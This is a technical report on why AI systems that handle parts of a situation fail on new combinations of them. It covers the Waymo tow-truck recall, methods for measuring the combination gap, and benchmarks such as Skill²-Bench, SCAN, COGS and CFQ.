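# Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations as a source of AI failure

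## What a combination failure is

A combination failure occurs when an AI system can handle each part of a situation separately but makes an error when the parts appear together. These failures occur in driverless cars, language models and AI agents (models that act through tools such as email or a web browser). The common practice of testing one ability at a time can miss them. One of the clearest public cases comes from Phoenix, Arizona.

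On December 11, 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was improperly driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on its right. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had a rider, and nobody was hurt, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

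Waymo had already replaced the software on all 444 affected vehicles when it filed recall 24E-013 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), limits the defect to cases where a towed vehicle's rearmost wheels are turned, so that it stays at an angle to the tow truck. (On a pickup facing backwards, the rearmost wheels are the ones that steer.) When the software encountered "a combination of vehicles in such a configuration", it could mispredict where the towed vehicle would go next. Waymo attributed this to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. The direction a vehicle points is usually a good clue to where it is heading, but for this pickup it was misleading throughout the tow.

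The software could probably handle the parts separately, but this is an inference, because the filing describes no test of ordinary towing. The filing limits the defect to the angled case, which would be odd if the cars had trouble with tow trucks in general. By February 2024 the fleet had also driven more than ten million miles with nobody at the wheel, and tow trucks and pickups are common on American roads. In the second collision, minutes after the first, the same software made the same error on the same arrangement, which suggests that the cause was the arrangement rather than a stray fault in one car.

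### Factors, values and combinations

A *factor* is a feature of a situation that can vary, and a *value* is one setting of it. In Phoenix the factors (with their values in parentheses) included the type of vehicle ahead (pickup), how it was moving (under tow), which way it faced (backwards), its angle to the vehicle in front of it (large and persistent) and its position on the road (across two lanes). A *combination* is a set of values, from two or more factors, that occur together.

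The combination that causes a failure may include only a few details of the situation. Waymo's description of the defect mentions neither pickups nor vehicles that face backwards; a vehicle towed at a persistent angle seems to be enough. Anyone who finds such a failure then has to work out which details caused it, since any real scene contains dozens and most have nothing to do with the error.

More precisely, a *combination failure* is a failure on a whole whose parts the system handles, where such failures occur more often than its errors on the parts can explain. Whether the system handles the parts depends on how the tester lists the factors. Suppose that no towed vehicle in the training data ever held a steep angle for long. If the list includes "angle to the towing vehicle", the Phoenix cars met a new value. If it includes "heading relative to the lane" instead, the value "diagonal"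 is familiar from every lane change, and only its pairing with a tow was new. The road itself doesn't determine which list is right, so a tester has to fix the list before running the test. Otherwise, the same failure could be classified either way afterwards.

### What is not a combination failure

Had the software never met a tow truck at all, the collision would have a simpler diagnosis and a simpler remedy: add tow trucks to the training data. In 2023 Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, turned this distinction into a formal condition. Let *P* be the distribution of training situations and *Q* the distribution of test situations, each made of components numbered *k* = 1, 2 and so on. The support of a distribution, written "supp", is the set of values that can occur under it. The test concerns recombination only if

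supp *P*ₖ = supp *Q*ₖ for every *k*,

that is, if each component, taken alone, ranges over the same values in training and in the test. Their example uses pictures of two simple shapes that vary in position, size, colour and form. In the training pictures one shape always keeps a base setting while the other varies. If each shape had ten settings, training would contain only 19 of the 100 possible pairs, yet every setting of both shapes would be in it somewhere. A neural network that received the settings as input learned to draw the training pictures almost perfectly and failed on the remaining pairs.

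When a test involves both unfamiliar parts and new combinations of familiar ones, a low score could come from either. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models on basic operations and then set them a harder task, building a KD-tree, which is a structure for organising points in several dimensions. The task also needs an operation absent from the training, splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. The researchers concluded that transfer remains difficult when a model must acquire new operations as well as recombine old ones. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by laying out all the values on a grid and scoring new pairings of familiar values separately from pairings in which one value lies outside the trained range.

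Combination failures also differ from failures caused by length. A system may follow three familiar steps correctly but fail at thirty of the same kind. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) tests for this separately from whether a model can recombine known parts and rules. People have the same weakness. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Every word is easy and the one rule for attaching a clause is familiar, but the rule applies twice and most readers get stuck. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory, and pointed out that pencil and paper often improve people's performance with language. Such an aid would not have helped in Phoenix, where the scene was short. A fair test of combinations therefore keeps the number of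 steps constant while changing which parts are combined.

Occasional errors on the parts can make a system fail at the whole task without any combination failure. If it gets each of ten parts right 98% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all ten right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Evidence of a combination failure therefore has to show a success rate lower than the product of the success rates on the parts. This report calls that shortfall the combination gap.

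*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an unusually large drop in accuracy when language models combine two skills. Each skill was one small operation that a model learned through a short block of trained input, while its own weights stayed fixed. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. If two skills each work nine times in ten, they should work together about eight times in ten. When the researchers asked for both operations in a single call to the model, average accuracy on the digit tasks was between 0.9% and 6.4%, depending on the model. On all four models, all 27 ordered pairs of skills scored significantly below the product of their separate accuracies. With one call for each operation, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

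The experiment is clean but narrow, with small models and artificial tasks. The comparison between one call and two is also uneven, because two calls give a model extra computation and a written intermediate result. The same skills did combine well, with a median accuracy of 100%, when paired with an operation already present during their training. So the models could carry out two operations in one call, but they failed when the two blocks had never been together in training.

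### Why nobody can test everything

Testing every complete situation is impractical because the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Suppose a driving system faces 20 factors with three values each, such as a dry, wet or icy road, or day, dusk or night. That makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, situations. At one simulated test per second, testing them all once would take about 110 years, and each new version of the software would need another pass. One more factor with three values would triple the number of situations. Dividing each factor into more values also increases the number, and Bryce, Lei and colleagues give the count for 20 factors with five values each as about 95 trillion.

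Software engineers have faced this problem for decades. NIST, the US standards institute, describes exhaustive testing as nearly always impossible, but it also reports that one or two interacting parameters accounted for most failures in the applications that researchers examined. How far that holds for AI systems is a separate question, but it gives a reason to think that testers can do much better than pick situations blindly.

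A developer also can't dismiss untested combinations as too rare to matter. Waymo described the Phoenix arrangement as exceptionally unlikely, but its fleet still encountered it. ABC15's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* notes that unusual situations come up with some frequency once vehicles cover millions of miles a day. There are also many kinds of unusual situations, so a fleet is far more likely to encounter at least one of them than any particular one.

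### Where the research comes from

Researchers in three fields study the problem, mostly without referring to one another's work. The oldest research is on *compositional generalization*, which means correct behaviour on new combinations of elements that each appeared in training. This research began with language and has since spread. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), a paper on robot control, cites studies of computer vision, large language models, and robots that face new pairings of, for example, object type and table height.

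The language research builds on an argument about the human mind by Fodor and Pylyshyn, who observed that some abilities always occur together. For example, any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property *systematicity* and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist who has memorised "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" may be unable to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because he learned each entry separately. People do learn vocabulary this way, so a person may know the word "cat" but no word for a deciduous conifer. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that speakers can produce both sentences in such a pair because they build them from the same pieces by the same rule, and that thoughts must have pieces too. A neural network need not have such pieces, so it could in principle learn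 one sentence without the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that engineers could build a network that behaves systematically, but denied that anything about networks as such explains or guarantees that behaviour. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) separates systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations. Safety testers care mainly about behaviour, but how much they can infer from a test depends on the system's representations. Success on one arrangement is good evidence about the others if the system builds its responses from shared pieces, but is little evidence about them if it works more like the phrase book.

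Researchers still disagree about which description fits current systems better. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, hold that large models now recombine ideas well enough to undercut the old contrast with human minds. They grant that a gap remains, though "smaller than ever before", and list statistically rare combinations and matching properties to the right objects among the things image systems still get wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, re-examined a training method that Lake and Marco Baroni had published in 2023 as an answer to the challenge. The resulting model struggled with rules only slightly different from its training rules, and it behaved unsystematically even on many problems of the kind it was trained on. This seriously weakens the 2023 claim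 but has less bearing on large language models, because the model learned only small artificial languages.

Developers of driverless cars encountered the problem through practical work. In scenario-based testing, they describe how a traffic situation unfolds, in anything from a single sentence to exact numbers for a simulator, and run the driving software through it. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, stresses the need to identify the scenarios that fit the domain in which a vehicle is meant to operate.

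Safety testing for agents that use several tools is the newest of the three fields. An agent's owner can extend it with add-ons, which are installable packages of instructions and tools, and may have vetted each one separately. *When Skills Fail to Compose* reviews research that found that add-ons installed together can conflict, and that an average improvement across a collection can hide combinations that do harm.

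Two questions arise in all three fields. The first is whether systems that handle the parts fail on combinations of them, and do so more than their errors on the parts predict. The second is which combinations to test, since nobody can test them all.

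## Measuring whether the whole is worse than its parts predict

To measure the combination gap, a tester needs success rates for the parts and for the whole. Suppose an agent gets each of a task's five parts right 95% of the time when tested on that part alone. If the errors are independent, it should get all five right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If it completes the whole task only 60% of the time, the gap is 17 percentage points.

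Subtracting the success rate on the whole from the average rate on the parts can mislead. *CDR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models clean and label text, reports a composition gap of 28 points because models averaged 58.8% on single operations and 30.8% on tasks that combine them. But two independent operations that each succeed 58.8% of the time would both succeed only about 35% of the time, and three would all succeed about 20% of the time. The models may therefore have done slightly worse than their errors on the parts predict if a typical task combines two operations, or better if it combines three.

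### When errors on the parts are related

Errors on different parts are rarely independent in practice. A badly worded request can make an agent fail on several parts at once. When errors fall on the same few attempts in this way, the success rate for the whole is higher than the product of the parts' success rates. It is lower if the errors tend to fall on different attempts.

There are limits to both effects. The whole fails when at least one part fails. If the errors never coincide, five parts that each fail 5% of the time spoil 25% of the attempts, so 75% succeed. If the errors always coincide, the same 5% of attempts fail on every part, and 95% succeed. Every other pattern falls between these two. For parts with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

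1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)] ≤ success on the whole ≤ the smallest *p*,

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative.

The observed 60% is therefore 15 points below the lowest rate that the agent's errors on the parts could produce, however those errors are related. A result of 76% would be below the product but inside the range, so errors on the parts could still explain it. The limits assume that each part succeeds as often inside the whole as it does alone, and that the whole needs nothing beyond its parts. A result below 75% means that at least one of these assumptions is false.

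The lower limit is useful only when the parts are few and reliable. With ten parts at 90% each, the product is 35% and the lower limit is zero, so even a system that always failed the whole would fall within the range.

The calculation also fails, less obviously, when testers count the best of several attempts. Many benchmarks treat a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an example with two parts, each with a 50% chance of success, and two attempts. The model solves each part at least once 75% of the time, so the product for both is 56%. But an attempt at the whole problem has to get both parts right, which happens 25% of the time in one attempt and at least once in two attempts 44% of the time. The whole scores 12 points below the prediction even though combining the parts made neither one harder. Testers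 can avoid this by comparing success rates on single attempts.

### What makes the comparison fair

The items should be the same alone and combined. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) placed several unrelated tasks, word for word, in one prompt. They used only tasks that the model had already solved alone in three out of three attempts, then ran the single tasks again to get a baseline. The second run is needed because a model with an 80% chance of solving a task will pass three out of three about half the time, so the selected tasks include some that the model will sometimes fail even alone. Comparing the combined result with an assumed 100% would wrongly attribute those failures to the combination.

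A combined prompt is also longer, and length alone can hurt performance. One remedy is to pad the single-part tests to about the length of the combined prompt. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark of everyday problems that mix a commonsense step with an arithmetic step, includes a similar control in which models answer the first step again with extra context around it. Li and colleagues checked whether their models were running out of context and found that most responses used less than a quarter of what was available.

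When a score is an average over steps, errors that pass from one step to the next can lower it even if there is no combination failure. For example, if each of five steps is 95% accurate on its own and any error ruins all the later steps, the average score falls from 95% to 86%, because the same mistake is counted again at each later step. Scoring a task as correct only when every step is right avoids this problem, since further errors don't change the score of a task that has already failed.

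Testers can prevent this by supplying the correct result of each earlier step. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did so with 354 mathematics problems, which a stronger model had split into steps. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, a model solved every tested step alone but never solved the whole problem, even when given the list of steps and all their answers. Another language model reviewed these cases and attributed 22–29% of them to grading or format errors. Excluding those leaves 24–37% of the problems.

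Those shares don't describe mathematics problems in general, because the researchers kept only problems that one of the six models failed as wholes but solved in steps. They also left the last step, joining the intermediate answers, out of the single-step tests because it would have given away the solution, so the models may simply have been bad at that step. Still, Qwen3-8B's results on one problem are hard to explain away. It solved both steps in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times, even when given both answers. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved it from the same material in six of eight attempts.

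The grading method can shrink or widen the measured gap. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) gave a model five writing instructions at once, such as a length limit and a ban on certain punctuation. Under automatic rule-based checks, 57% of the responses met all five. A language model acting as judge accepted 82%, which would have hidden much of the drop in performance. A strict grader can also create a drop. In experiments by Li and colleagues, one small model's score on simple factual questions fell from 81.5% to 28.6% when six questions shared a prompt, which they attribute to answers that no longer followed the required format.

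Finally, both the parts and the whole need enough trials, because the predicted rate is uncertain too. If the tester runs each of the five parts 100 times and the whole task 100 times, the standard error is about 5 points for the observed 60% and about 4 for the predicted 77%. The observed gap is 17 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 30. That is enough to show that a gap exists, but a test of this size would usually miss a true gap of 5 points. Ten times as many trials would shrink the margin of error to about 4 points either way. The trials should also cover many different items, since running one item a hundred times provides little evidence about how the system will do on others.

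### The compositionality gap

Researchers have measured something similar in language models since 2022, when Ofir Press and colleagues described a *compositionality gap* in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They asked questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that required combining two pieces of knowledge in sequence. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples in which a model gets both steps right separately but gets the combination wrong. It also reports the gap in later models, on tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author.

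The compositionality gap doesn't account for chance errors. Suppose a model gets each link in a two-link chain right 95% of the time, with errors occurring at random. On about 9% of the examples, it will get both links right when asked separately but get the chain wrong, so it will show a compositionality gap even though it has no trouble combining the links.

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. Its questions concern the dates of historical events, such as which of several events came first. A case counts only if the model recalls every fact correctly under several different wordings and also answers each sub-question correctly. The wording check removed 15–44% of the cases that passed the sub-question check and lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points.

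The remaining gap was large for some small models and absent in others. Three models with almost equally stable knowledge of the facts failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that combine two facts, though these figures rest on only 17 to 25 questions per model. Yu and colleagues also judged that 28% of all the failures they examined were scoring or format errors. When they let one model reason at length before answering, it correctly answered 70–75% of the longer questions it had previously failed. The measured gap therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the model, so testers should use the same settings that the deployed system will use.

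*AgentCoMa* comes closest to measuring the combination gap as defined here. It compares how often a model answers a whole question correctly with how often it gets both steps of that question right separately, so it accounts for some questions being harder than others. Models averaged 51% on the whole questions, 29 points lower than on the separate steps. The gap was as large for models trained to reason as for the rest. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

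### Skill²-Bench

The broadest recent attempt is *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Skill²-Bench, a benchmark built from 558 skills in nine domains: mathematics, coding, science, planning, logic, information extraction, instruction following, context retrieval and creative writing. Its 300 tasks have two to ten steps, and each step comes from a different domain than the one before. In one example task, the model picks the cheapest suitable flight and hotel from a table, works out the remaining budget, plans a day of conference sessions, recalls the hotel and budget, revises the plan after a change, and writes an email to a manager about it.

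To grade tasks by difficulty, He and colleagues introduced *skill entropy*, which estimates how hard it is to switch from one skill to another. The name is only an analogy, and the quantity is a ratio of accuracies:

SkE(*a*, *b*) = (½[*A*(*a*) + *A*(*b*)] + 0.1) / (*A*(*a*, *b*) + 0.1).

Here *A*(*a*) and *A*(*b*) are a reference model's accuracy on each skill alone, and *A*(*a*, *b*) is its average accuracy per step on two-step tasks that use *a* first and *b* second. The 0.1 keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large when accuracy is close to zero. Suppose the model scores 90% on *a* alone, 70% on *b* alone, and 60% per step when it does *a* and then *b*. The value is (0.80 + 0.10) / (0.60 + 0.10), or about 1.29. If chaining the skills did not lower accuracy, the value would be 1. The order matters because switching from planning to extracting information may be harder than the reverse.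 The skill entropy of a whole task is the average of these values over its switches.

This formula's baseline is an average, while the combination gap uses a product, because Skill²-Bench scores each step and doesn't require every step to be right. He and colleagues tested eight commercial and four open models, asking each question alone and then as part of a full task. The figures below are averages over five of the domains, for six of the twelve models.

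| Model | Steps alone | Steps within a combined task | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | −4.6 |
| o4-mini | 59.1% | 52.2% | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 19.9% | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% | −12.6 |

All twelve models lost accuracy. Losing a few points per step can matter a lot to a user who needs every step to be right. If errors are independent, a model with 75.0% accuracy per step would complete 24% of five-step tasks perfectly, and one with 70.7% would complete 18%. Among the strongest models, accuracy fell most on planning, from 88.4% to 76.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.2% to 44.5% for GPT-5.5.

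The most common failure that He and colleagues found was reusing the previous step's skill and type of answer. In one case, a model that had just finished a geometry calculation was asked to create a theme in a long passage, and it gave a short number instead. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in older open models. They used examples to teach a model two small operations, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, and then asked for both. The models often performed only one, and extra examples of one operation made them more likely to do just that one.

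In Skill²-Bench, He and colleagues found that four of the stronger models failed 9–17% of the steps they had solved when given each step alone, once those steps were part of a larger task. In 31–62% of these new failures, the model had labelled the step with a skill from the wrong domain. The wrong label may not have caused the failure, since a model that misunderstands a step could both mislabel it and get it wrong.

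### How far the result holds

Of the 60 pairs of model and domain that He and colleagues report in both settings, eight improved when the steps were combined. Most of the gains were tiny, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 47.4% to 58.6% on logic and o4-mini from 50.0% to 59.5% on science. Chance may explain part of these gains, and context can also help a model. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, likewise found that most did worse on combined questions, while two did better on one type. A change in a single domain score is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than the consistent fall in the averages.

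The difficulty scale is less reliable than the averages. It is based on the drops of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, so finding that this model does worse on "hard" tasks is partly circular. The other models do provide a real test, and nearly all of them scored lower on the hardest third of tasks than on the easiest. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception, with 42.6% on the easiest third and 42.7% on the hardest. However, these are raw scores on combined tasks, with no scores at each difficulty level for the same steps done alone, so some tasks may rank as hard simply because their steps are hard. The formula adds to this problem because the same drop produces a higher value when the model starts from a lower score. A ten-point drop gives 1.125 from a starting score of 80%, but 1.33 from 30%.

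The individual values are also noisy. Testing every ordered pair of 558 skills would have taken more than 300,000 comparisons, so He and colleagues estimated each value by multiplying two simpler ones, for switching from a skill to a domain and from a domain to a skill. Each of these rests on five two-step tasks, or ten answers. At an accuracy of 80%, one extra wrong answer moves the value from 1.00 to 1.125. They did check the scale by rebuilding it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with GPT-5.5, and more than 80% of the tasks stayed in the same third. The grouping into thirds is therefore usable, but a tester shouldn't rely on the value for a particular pair of skills. (He and colleagues also used the measure as a training reward.)

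A larger doubt is what caused the drop. In the combined setting, a model received a scenario and up to ten questions in one prompt, while in the separate setting it received one question and no scenario. The benchmark also requires each step to depend on the previous answer, so an early error could make later answers wrong. This can't have happened every time, because at 75% accuracy per step, even a two-step task would then lose 9 points on average. But it could have happened often enough to account for much of a 4-point drop. The open models were also limited to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) per response, which the answer to one question could use in full but the answers to ten had to share. This may have enlarged the smaller models' drops.

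### Switching skills or just doing more at once

Newer models have replaced the three strongest models in the table. Li and colleagues tested one of the newer models, Claude Opus 5, on graduate-level science questions. With ten questions in a prompt, its accuracy fell by about 7 points on questions it had answered correctly in all three selection runs, when each was asked alone. That is a larger drop than the strongest models had on Skill²-Bench, although these questions were all of one type and no answer depended on another. With six questions per prompt, the average length of a Skill²-Bench task, Claude Opus 5's accuracy over the full question set fell by only 0.9 points.

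So handling several things at once can hurt performance even when there is nothing to combine. Li and colleagues found that the open models spent less reasoning on each question as the number of questions grew, and that accuracy fell most on the questions that needed the most reasoning. On two sets of easy questions, accuracy mostly held steady or rose. Using only the number of instructions, Harada and colleagues could predict to within about 10% how often a model would follow all of them, even for combinations they hadn't tried. In that setting, the number of instructions evidently mattered more than which ones the model received. But the instructions were simple and chosen not to conflict, so the finding may not apply to tools or road situations that interfere with one another.

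A tester can separate the effect of doing more at once from the effect of mixing different kinds of parts by adding a third set of prompts. These match the mixed prompts in length and number of parts, but all the parts in each prompt are of the same kind. The drop in performance from the single parts to this set measures the effect of doing more at once. Any further drop on the mixed prompts, beyond what the difficulty of their parts predicts, comes from the mixture.

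## Holding combinations out of the training data

A model may succeed on a combination because that combination was in its training data, in which case its success is weak evidence that it can handle new ones. Most of the tests described so far can't rule this out, because the testers used finished models and didn't know everything in the training data.

A researcher who controls the training data can test whether a model fails because a combination is new. The researcher trains the model on every part but withholds some combinations of those parts, then tests the model on the withheld combinations. As a control, the researcher also tests it on fresh examples of combinations that were in the training data. If the model passes the control but fails on the withheld combinations, it can use the parts in familiar arrangements, so the failures must come from the new combinations.

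### SCAN and the missing "jump"

Lake and Baroni ran this experiment in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), using SCAN, an artificial language of 13 words. A model reads a command and outputs the actions that carry it out. For the command "jump around right", the correct output is RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP, a full circle with a jump after each quarter turn. Words such as "twice", "opposite" and "and" always work the same way. The grammar produces 20,910 commands.

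The models were recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the main type of model used for machine translation. Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The scores below are for the best network on each split, averaged over five training runs.

| Split | What the training lacks | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
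| "Turn left" | Every longer command that contains "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Length | Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" | Every longer command that contains "jump" | 1.2% |

Models are usually tested on a random split of the data, which would have hidden the problem here. Each command in the random test set is new as a whole, but its parts appear in many training commands. Even after training on only 4% of the commands, one network got about 93% of the test commands right.

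In both the "turn left" and "jump" splits, the network is trained on the bare command thousands of times, along with all the longer commands that use other verbs, and is then tested on commands like "jump twice". Lake and Baroni traced the huge difference in scores to the outputs. The action LTURN is also part of the correct answer to "walk left" and many other commands, so the networks were trained to produce it in many different sequences, while JUMP was only ever the answer to "jump". A tester who withholds a combination should therefore check that it is missing from the training outputs as well as the inputs.

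The "jump" split may be too hard a test, because a network that has seen "jump" only on its own has little evidence that it works like "walk". Lake and Baroni checked this by adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training. With eight, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. So the network could learn the pattern, but only gradually, whereas Lake and Baroni suspect that people would have no trouble with the original split. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization.

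A later version of the test is closer to the Phoenix collision. Hupkes and colleagues recount that it rearranges only familiar words, such as "jump", "around" and "right", into commands like "jump around right". The researchers who ran it saw more generalization than before but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

Results on the length split also reflect trouble with long outputs, which this report earlier distinguished from combination failures. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce outputs of the correct length, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

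The network scored well on "turn left" overall, but its errors followed a strange pattern. In one typical run, it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A tester who looked only at the average score would have missed these failures, which were on some of the simplest commands.

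### Familiar words in new roles

SCAN covers only a small part of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) runs a similar experiment with more natural sentences, which a model has to translate into logical formulas. The training data include "A hedgehog ate the cake" but never use "hedgehog" as the object of a verb, while the test set includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test set covers 21 such gaps, with 1,000 sentences for each.

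The models scored 96–99% on new sentences like those in training and 16–35% on sentences with the held-out combinations. They did better when the new combination was a familiar word in a familiar structure than when it was two familiar structures together. For instance, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occurred in training only as objects, and accuracy was close to zero when such a phrase was the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned".

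Anyone who copies this design needs more than one training run. When networks of the same type were trained on the same data from different random starting points, their scores on the held-out combinations had a standard deviation of 6–8 points. The output format also matters, because a model that works out the meaning but gets the notation wrong scores no better than one that understood nothing. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of the output formulas that strongly affect the scores, and argued that this undermines COGS as a test of whether a model understands sentences.

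### Choosing the split by calculation

In SCAN and COGS, a person has to decide which combinations to withhold. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced most of that judgement with a calculation. They built CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 English questions, each paired with the database query that answers it. One of them is "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each question and how they fitted together.

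The method first breaks every question into *atoms*, the single rules, such as the rule for a verb or a form of question. It then lists the *compounds*, groups of rules that work together in a question. Atoms are roughly what this report calls values, and compounds are roughly what it calls combinations. Keysers and colleagues gave less weight to compounds that nearly always occur inside a particular larger one, to avoid counting the same thing twice.

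The next step is to measure how much the training set and the test set differ. Let *p*ₖ be the share of item *k* among all the items in the training set, and *q*ₖ its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient is

*C*_α(*P*‖*Q*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ^α · *q*ₖ^(1−α).

It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no item in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a divergence. Keysers and colleagues used one for atoms and one for compounds:

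atom divergence = 1 − *C*₀.₅, compound divergence = 1 − *C*₀.₁.

With α = 0.5, both sets count equally, so the atom divergence is low only if each atom is about as common in training as in the test. With α = 0.1, a compound's share of the training set has little influence unless it is zero or tiny, so the compound divergence depends mainly on whether the test compounds appear in training at all.

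Suppose, for example, that a toy dataset has four types of question, which combine two forms ("Who…?" and "Did Nolan…?") with two verbs ("direct" and "produce"). Each question has two atoms, its form and its verb, and one compound, the pair of them. The training set and the test set have 100 questions each.

| Split | Training set | Test set | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
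| Random | 25 of each type | 25 of each type | 0 | 0 |
| By verb | 50 who + direct, 50 did + direct | 50 who + produce, 50 did + produce | 0.5 | 1 |
| By pair | 50 who + direct, 50 did + produce | 50 who + produce, 50 did + direct | 0 | 1 |
| By pair, with a leak | 45 who + direct, 45 did + produce, 5 who + produce, 5 did + direct | 50 who + produce, 50 did + direct | 0 | 0.21 |

In the split by verb, each form of question makes up a quarter of the atoms in both sets and contributes √(¼ × ¼) = ¼ to the coefficient. The verbs contribute nothing, because neither occurs in both sets. The coefficient is therefore ½, and so is the atom divergence. All the compounds in the test are new, but the model could score low simply because the verb "produce" never appeared in training.

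The split by pair removes that problem. Every atom makes up a quarter of both sets, so the atom divergence is 1 − 4 × ¼ = 0. No compound occurs in both sets, so the compound divergence is 1. In the last row, ten stray questions in the training set use the test's pairs. The coefficient for compounds is then 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.79, and the divergence drops to 0.21. With α = 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would drop only to 0.68. The larger drop seems right, because in SCAN a handful of longer "jump" commands in the training set greatly improved the scores.

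The last step is to build the split with an algorithm that starts with empty training and test sets. It adds one question at a time, choosing whichever keeps the two divergences closest to their targets, and sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. For the hardest splits, Keysers and colleagues limited the atom divergence to 0.02 and made the compound divergence as high as they could, about 0.7.

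They trained three types of network on about 96,000 questions:

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

(An LSTM is a type of recurrent network. The transformer is the design behind today's language models.)

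Between the two extremes, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, while differences in length explained only 11–22%. Withholding whole question patterns is a simpler way to split the data, but it is a poor substitute for withholding combinations, because different patterns share so many pieces. When Keysers and colleagues made sure that no question pattern in the test set occurred in training, the compound divergence was only 0.005.

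The method has weaknesses. Even in the hardest splits, test questions are somewhat longer than training questions. Results also vary between splits, so a tester needs several. On one of the three hardest CFQ splits, accuracy was 29–37%, about twice the average. A high compound divergence also doesn't guarantee that any particular combination is missing from the training data, which is why Kim and Linzen preferred to withhold theirs completely. A tester who worries about one dangerous combination should do the same, and use compound divergence to estimate how a system copes with new combinations in general.

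Developers usually adjust a model's settings until it does well on a sample that resembles the test. Keysers and colleagues also advise keeping the held-out combinations out of this sample. Otherwise the settings carry information about them, and the test no longer measures how the model would handle unfamiliar combinations.

### Training a network to recombine

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) showed that an ordinary transformer, trained differently, could pass most of the tests that earlier networks had failed. Their method, *meta-learning for compositionality*, trains the network on a long series of small learning problems called episodes. In each episode the words have new meanings. The network gets study examples that demonstrate those meanings, then has to answer a query that uses a word in a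 way the examples do not show. Memorising meanings from earlier episodes doesn't help, so the network can only succeed by working out the word's meaning from the examples and combining it with the rest of the query.

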